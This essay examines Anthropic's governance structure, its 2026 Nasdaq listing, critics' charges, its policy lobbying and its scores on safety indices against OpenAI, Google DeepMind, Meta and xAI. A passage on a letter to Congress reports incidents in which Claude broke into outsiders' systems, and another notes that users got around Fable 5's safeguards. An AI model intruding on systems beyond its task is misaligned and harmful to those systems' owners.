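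Lichtenberg (2026) describes the founders' share in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share has no economic value, and new stock cannot dilute it. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but this will not reduce their votes. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Four of the seven can therefore decide how the share's votes are cast today, and two could if only three were left. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

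According to the prospectus, people who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They cannot overrule the Trust. Nor can the founders alone, because their 50.1% does not give them a vote on the Trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. On that reading, the Trust's last formal protection against the founders is that they need the employees' consent.

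In OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, staff and investors prevailed over the board without any formal power. Anthropic has reduced its investors' role and formally given its employees something like the influence OpenAI's staff had. Those employees may well care more about safety than outside shareholders do, and Zarkesh, despite his criticism, believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people. But employees also tend to own stock and admire the founders, so they are unlikely to side with the Trust in a similar dispute.

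Extra votes protect Anthropic's founders against the shareholders for as long as at least three founders stay. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the votes were meant to do this, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had them before. The arrangement protects safety only if the founders remain committed to safety.

The Trust's membership has also moved away from the original description. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One of the five places was vacant in October. All four are distinguished and independent, but none became known for AI research, and Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body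 and not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to rely on directors, staff or outside reviewers to tell them that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic's structure has drifted less than its wording. It gave the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board, as promised, and has since added to the Trust's powers. The founders' share departs from the 2023 design, but it mainly reduced investors' power.

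### The listing and the MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that about 430 people had signed it by the evening of the listing.

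The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and several leaders of groups that want to pause AI development. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and so presumably does not object to Anthropic's speed. The signatories share a distrust of a company that claims to be more responsible than its rivals, or, as the Center's director Dan Hendrycks put it, one that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

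*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three main charges. The first is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this. He also found that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic could answer, without contradicting itself, that the technology is dangerous and that a careful company should build it first, but that would not make the race any safer.

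The Center's second charge, that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February, is true. The Center says Anthropic did this "quietly", which is unfair because Anthropic published a long explanation of the new policy, version 3.0. "Quietly" is a much better description of how Anthropic widened an exception in 2024 and dropped a promise in March 2025. Whether the third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is true depends on its record with particular laws.

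The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic because of its branding. That is a reasonable ground for accusing a company of hypocrisy, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic is safer than the companies a customer or recruit might choose instead. Some signatories may well think it is.

### Staying ahead as a safety measure

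Zarkesh criticizes Anthropic even though he thinks its founders were sincere. If Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead looks to them like a way to make the world safer. They then have a safety argument, as well as a commercial one, against any precaution that might make Anthropic lose its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification seemed to be required for decisions that risked falling behind.

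He also thinks this gives Anthropic a reason to keep believing the worst of its competitors, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify racing them. He found it very uncomfortable to consider that his own work might have done harm, and says he did not see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. Like moral licensing, such reasoning would make a safety brand harmful, but it does not require complacency, so it could affect even people who worry constantly about safety.

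Zarkesh's account fits the defence of version 3.0, which holds that a pause by Anthropic could leave the world less safe. But the account is hard to test, because the same reasoning would be correct if competitors really were more careless. It also comes from only one former employee, who wrote the letter after months of talking to people at other labs and in AI safety.

Anthropic has done better with its existing models. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and has continued to work on them. By April 2026 it had reached two of the Roadmap's goals: launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal required it to slow down, and it has since replaced the first with more detailed goals. Anthropic's conduct has drifted mainly in how hard it pushes to build more capable models, and much less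 in the precautions it takes with each one.

Anthropic did sometimes meet a high standard. Zarkesh himself credits it with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices" in 2026, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work.

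## What Anthropic did when safety was costly

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done that he thought did not fit its safety mission. He was angry about a newly leaked federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. Two days later Dario Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled some of Calvin's examples better.

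Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, goes through both lists. Four of Calvin's items were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion of deals for computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business. Two more items were about weaker safety policies, which he defended as necessary flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three, which were the draft bill, a letter to Congress, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

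Amodei's list included Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, its delayed release of its Mythos models, its biological safeguards and its support for a California safety law. It also included Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These items are good evidence only if Anthropic made a real sacrifice and competitors in the same position did not.

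### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed about its terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was otherwise willing to do military work. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to control them.

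In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give up the two conditions. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the designation could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was suing for relief, but even a small fraction of that amount would exceed the value of the contract.

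Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two different laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August a judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision lets the government treat more kinds of conduct as a supply-chain risk. If so, the next company to refuse the Pentagon's terms may lose more than Anthropic did.

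Anthropic's competitors took the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained similar limits, but it let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. He later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google signed its agreement two months later.

The refusal did bring Anthropic some business. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, and the government was pressing it to sign. It may have worried that its staff would revolt if it gave in, although that would itself be an effect of recruiting people on a promise of safety. Conviction best explains this decision, which is the strongest item on either list.

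### Holding back Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them, to defend computer systems. The models were unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before a general release. Amodei thinks the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

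Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much that lead was worth. The models were also expensive to run, so Anthropic might have struggled to offer them to all its customers in February anyway. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also good publicity for it. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly, but believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

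The delay probably did some good. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had therefore been about eight months ahead, and for half that time it gave the technology only to defenders. In September OpenAI and Google took similar precautions with Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but OpenAI planned to widen access within days, whereas Anthropic had waited about four months.

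Anthropic was much less willing to withhold a model on someone else's orders. In June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Shortly afterwards the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, and it restored them on 1 July. It protested that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. That may well be right, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

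### Biological safeguards

According to Amodei, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes mention them when trying to win Anthropic's customers. He says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for such weapons.

In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a prototype of the filters refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse only another 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version reduced the extra computing to about 1%. Anthropic has not published how much business it loses from biologists with legitimate questions, which makes up most of the remaining cost.

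OpenAI turned on comparable safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. Both companies were following their own safety frameworks, so having the filters does not distinguish Anthropic. Stricter filters would, but jokes and sales pitches are poor measures of strictness. Still, an attack would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the company, and the members of Responsible Care handled that kind of risk badly. Commercial interest gives Anthropic a reason to have some filter, but not one that annoys paying customers.

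### Speeding up while asking to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Calvin's complaint about spending is awkward for Amodei because Anthropic was using so much computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that this spending was ordinary business and began before the essay. But Anthropic could still cut spending it had already begun, and calling it ordinary is a weak defence for a company that asks to be seen as an exception.

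Anthropic looks like its competitors on speed, and its spending was ordinary. OpenAI had announced that it wanted an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full researcher by March 2028. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion, well above the figure Calvin objected to.

Anthropic has since made two modest concessions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. No security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead, a six-week delay halves its lead. OpenAI had paused its largest training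 run earlier, in August, though apparently for a shorter time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI would reach a decisive level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay that announced these measures a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

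### A letter about security incidents

Anthropic also wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. According to Calvin, the company said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had bad goals, and later backed away from that explanation. A badly configured test may explain how Claude could reach those systems, but not why a well-behaved model would attack them, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

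Being candid would have done Anthropic little harm beyond embarrassment, although it was preparing to sell shares at the time. OpenAI was more open about its own failings after the Hugging Face breach in July, but the victim was a well-known company, so OpenAI had less opportunity to play the incident down.

### Laws and elections

Companies reveal a good deal about their priorities when a government proposes to regulate them.

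| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Industry groups opposed |
| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Asked the White House for relief from state laws | Google asked for federal law to override state rules |
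| Illinois bill limiting labs' liability for catastrophes (2026) | Opposed | Supported | |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to punish a company for poor precautions before a disaster had happened. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then gave the bill lukewarm approval, but the governor vetoed it. The Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is therefore true of SB 1047, though Anthropic ended up closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta did.

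SB 53, a less demanding successor to SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic publicly encouraged California to pass it, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. Complying required little of Anthropic, which already published a framework, and its competitors had to meet the same requirement. But Anthropic faced political backlash. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening people to capture its regulators. Anthropic published a reply from Amodei, which also rejected claims that its models were politically biased.

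Calvin's second policy complaint concerns the separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with this law. He says it contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Anthropic supported the law, which makes safety promises enforceable, but by writing a separate framework it limited which of its own promises the law covers.

The federal draft was a more serious departure. In June 2026 Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The draft that leaked on 16 October made it difficult to stop one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also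 have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, without standards or licences. Since the labs could choose and pay them, evaluators would have had a reason to offer the least troublesome inspection. Courts would have had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and the risks of automated AI research.

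Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard such a substantial power against abuse. Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, since a judge had just found that the government had retaliated against it. But the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, and no state had mistreated Anthropic. Commercial interest and the hope of winning votes from legislators who want fewer state laws explain that part of the draft better than fear of abuse does.

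Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. On 30 November Amodei went further and wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to do more in most areas. This position was easier to take by then because none of the three main proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would have overridden stronger state laws.

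The labs differ more clearly in their political donations. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and would regulate Anthropic itself. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of its main donors, though he gave as an individual. The group's first targets included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections, mostly to support candidates friendly to the industry.

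Warning about AI has also brought Anthropic criticism. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before the company's stock-market listing. The same warnings may have helped Anthropic with investors and voters. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts suggest that both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, adds that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as its use in war.

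### Thompson and Soares on Anthropic's beliefs

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter about the technology business, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic sincerely believes in its own commitment to safety, and that this belief gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. Other companies soon offer cheap copies of the leading models, so a lab has strong commercial reasons to keep releasing better ones and to deal directly with users. Anthropic does what a business in its position would do, but can justify each step as a contribution to safety.

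This resembles moral licensing and is hard to test because it fits both lists. A company that trusted only itself might build its own chips and also defy the Pentagon. OpenAI has been at least as aggressive without the same reputation for conviction, so belief in one's own safety isn't necessary to explain the spending. Thompson's argument is more useful for explaining who Anthropic thinks should decide. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, then fought an order to withdraw it. It also chose to delay a training run, but drafted a law that would have made it hard for officials to block a model.

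There are exceptions. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's so that they can evaluate its systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If Anthropic lobbies as hard for those limits as it did for its October draft, Thompson's argument will look weaker.

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the AI race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his online name, So8res (2026), he argues that Anthropic's conduct does not fit its leaders' beliefs. He notes that heads of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but say they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than others. Soares is unsure whether that ever morally justifies taking part, but he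 is confident that anyone who does must also do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice. He objects that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill everyone.

This is partly a disagreement about facts. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. Continuing to build AI is consistent with those beliefs. The draft bill is harder to defend, because even someone who shares them should want a government that can stop a careless competitor. The bill is therefore better evidence for Soares's position than Anthropic's spending on chips.

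### Whether competitors followed

Amodei's general answer to his critics is the "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When recruits join because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

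Safety frameworks are the best evidence that competitors follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google followed in May 2024. But that same month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, so later ones may result as much from official pressure as from Anthropic's example. Anthropic also adopted biological filters and limited releases before its competitors did, but all the labs faced the same dangers as their models improved and might have adopted these measures independently.

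Weaker practices can spread the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar one six months later. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied it, but the timing is about as suggestive of copying as it is for the frameworks.

Competitors have been least willing to follow Anthropic when doing so would have harmed them most. They published safety frameworks and installed filters, which they could do and still compete. None of the other large labs joined Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, even though a shared refusal would have been much harder to punish.

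## The AI labs compared on the same measures

To tell whether a lab changed more than its competitors, we need to look at their histories as well as its own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has judged the main AI companies side by side four times since 2024.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. Seven experts from universities and non-profits then graded the companies in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

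| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

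The three labs with some form of safety brand took the top three places. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored just under 0.9. DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French company Mistral scored below 0.5.

Anthropic led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI narrowly beat it by testing for a wider range of dangers and using more varied outside testers. Anthropic had also lost an earlier advantage there. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it was the only company to have tested with human volunteers whether its model made biological attacks easier. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the model the institute examined.

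The leaders' grades are still low. No company earned more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are the fairest comparison group, because both train frontier models in the United States and neither has made safety central to its identity. The other four companies are harder to compare because Chinese law leaves companies less reason to make voluntary promises, and Mistral lets customers download and adapt its models. Mistral complained that the index penalizes this approach, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

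xAI is the less obvious choice, since its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about AI and personally supported California's SB 1047. But the company itself says little about safety, and the reviewers noticed a gap between Musk's statements and xAI's conduct. The company now goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to MITSMR Middle East.

xAI's most notorious failure came at the start of 2026, when users of its chatbot, Grok, had it alter photographs to undress real people. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, and that around 23,000 of them depicted children. xAI at first blamed the users. Eleven days later it announced restrictions, but people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI does have a safety framework, but it doesn't identify who decides whether to release a model. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful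 safety team.

Meta has a bad record with children too. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Court filings in the case alleged that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved letting minors use romantic chatbots despite warnings from staff. Meta called the allegation inaccurate and selective.

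Meta has improved on extreme risks. It published a more detailed framework in April 2026, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the framework gives Meta's board no power over releases, and the reviewers criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Families have also sued the safety-branded labs OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors, and modelled their case on New Mexico's against Meta (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Courts have not settled most of these claims, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits than one with few. Still, OpenAI and Google are harder to tell apart from Meta on harm to ordinary users than their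 grades suggest.

### Anthropic's lead over four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024. It published two more in 2025, the second of which was the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Edition | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
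| December 2024 | 42 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 because OpenAI improved faster during 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's lead over the average of Meta and xAI grew from 1.43 to 1.68, but only because xAI's score fell sharply in the latest edition. Anthropic's lead over Meta alone shrank slightly, from 1.48 to 1.34.

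Between the last two editions, Anthropic's score fell by 0.01 and the average score of Meta and xAI fell by 0.15. Anthropic's relative drift was therefore 0.01 − 0.15 = −0.14, so its score rose relative to the comparison group's in the same months that it removed its pause commitment.

Such small changes mean very little. If one of seven reviewers lowers a company's grade in one of the six areas from B to C, the overall score falls by 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.02, which is more than Anthropic's whole decline. The panel and the indicators also changed between editions. Military work, for example, was an indicator in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025.

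Even Meta's rise past xAI is partly due to the scoring method. The institute sends each company a questionnaire and counts a reply as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Meta did not answer the questionnaire in late 2025 but answered it in 2026, while xAI did the reverse. xAI's grade for information sharing dropped from C to D, which accounts for roughly a third of the fall in its overall score.

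The grades for safety frameworks are the most puzzling. Anthropic's grade rose with every edition, from D+ to C, C+ and B−, although the company narrowed its promises in 2025 and gave up the main one in February 2026. One reviewer in 2026 wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A change in the indicators probably explains part of this. In 2024 the institute had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. It then switched to four broad indicators covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. A policy can score well on all four by being detailed and well organized, even if it promises less than the policy it replaced. Anyone who looked only at the scores would therefore miss the industry's best-known case of drift.

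### Retreating together

The reviewers found that by mid-2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, and that some of the revised commitments depended on what competitors did.

Labs without a safety brand also promised to pause. Meta and xAI were among the companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks with conditions for halting development. The safety-branded labs acted sooner. Meta and xAI still had no framework in late November 2024, more than a year after Anthropic published the first one. But Meta later loosened its promises too, so the safety-branded labs' drift on pausing differs little from Meta's.

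In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause too. All three wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. Yet OpenAI paused some of its work alone two months later, so a lab can do more than it promises, as well as less.

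The labs also gave up their bans on military work within about 13 months of each other, except xAI, which had none. OpenAI went first, deleting "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, and Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

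These changes came so close together that they probably had a common cause. The government wanted the technology, and the companies had begun to describe AI as a contest between democracies and their adversaries. A safety brand did not slow the change, since Meta, which had no such brand, kept its ban about ten months longer than OpenAI did.

Anthropic still stood out in 2026 when it refused to drop its last two conditions on military use. But one of them, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, does not stop a model from helping people choose the wrong target. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, mostly girls. Press reports suggested that a targeting system containing Claude may have been involved, but nobody has publicly confirmed what part Claude played, if any. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used Claude,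 but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

### Promises to the White House

An earlier set of promises covers many more companies. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. A company gets a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contain enough evidence.

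OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Microsoft met 22, Amazon and Meta 20 each, and Apple, which had signed much later than the rest, only four. The average was 16.

The differences among the top three are too small to matter. Two researchers scored every company separately before comparing results, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. A lead of one indicator could therefore easily have been reversed.

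Meta does far better on the White House promises than in the safety index. The index's first edition, which covers almost the same period, gave Anthropic more than three times Meta's score, whereas Wang and colleagues put the two companies only four indicators apart. Many of the promises describe things that large companies do anyway. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

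The labs differed more on severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government institute access to their models for safety testing, and only they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its models. A safety brand seems to predict work on severe risks better than it predicts good corporate behaviour in general, although Google did not stand out on any of these three measures.

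SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, reached a similar result in 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. These ratings are not fully independent of the safety index, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the index's section on frameworks.

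### Size and the Frontier Model Forum

The six companies that scored highest on the White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Members met an average of 74.4% of the indicators, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Three members (Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) had no safety brand, so we can roughly separate membership from branding as explanations. These three averaged 69%, compared with 80% for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did have a safety brand. The gap of 11 percentage points is smaller than the 28 points by which the unbranded members led the non-members. On these promises, membership predicted a company's score better than branding did.

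Part of that gap is artificial, because companies earned the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum. The non-members also included companies such as Palantir that mainly build on other companies' models, so some of the promises hardly applied to them. Membership may simply identify the companies that train frontier models and can afford staff to test them and report on the tests.

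Inflection is a small test of branding outside the Forum. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, helped start it as a public benefit corporation, but it met only 11 indicators. Most of its staff had left for Microsoft by then, so its score may reflect their departure more than the company's original intentions.

Forum membership explains the safety index scores much less well. Meta joined in May 2024 and still came last that December, behind xAI, which was not a member. Size doesn't explain the scores either, since Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic and scored lower. In 2024 the institute considered giving small companies an extra third of a point and found this would not have changed the ranking.

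So branding fits the index better than either alternative, but five American companies are too few to separate the effect of a brand from the effect of the people who chose it.

### Grades for talking about safety

The index and the White House study both rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only published information, so a company that protected its models well but didn't disclose it scored zero for security. They also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

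The Future of Life Institute also uses press reports and tests by other researchers, but it acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A safety-branded company has more reason to publish such reports, which gives it more chances to earn credit.

Some of the institute's indicators come close to measuring the brand itself. One is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another is whether the company endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Using these indicators to show that safety branding predicts safe behaviour would be circular.

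Both of them belong to the information sharing area, as does the one for answering the questionnaire. Leaving that area out changes little. Anthropic would still lead OpenAI by about 0.3 points and Meta by about 1.2, though these figures are rough because the institute publishes only letter grades for each area.

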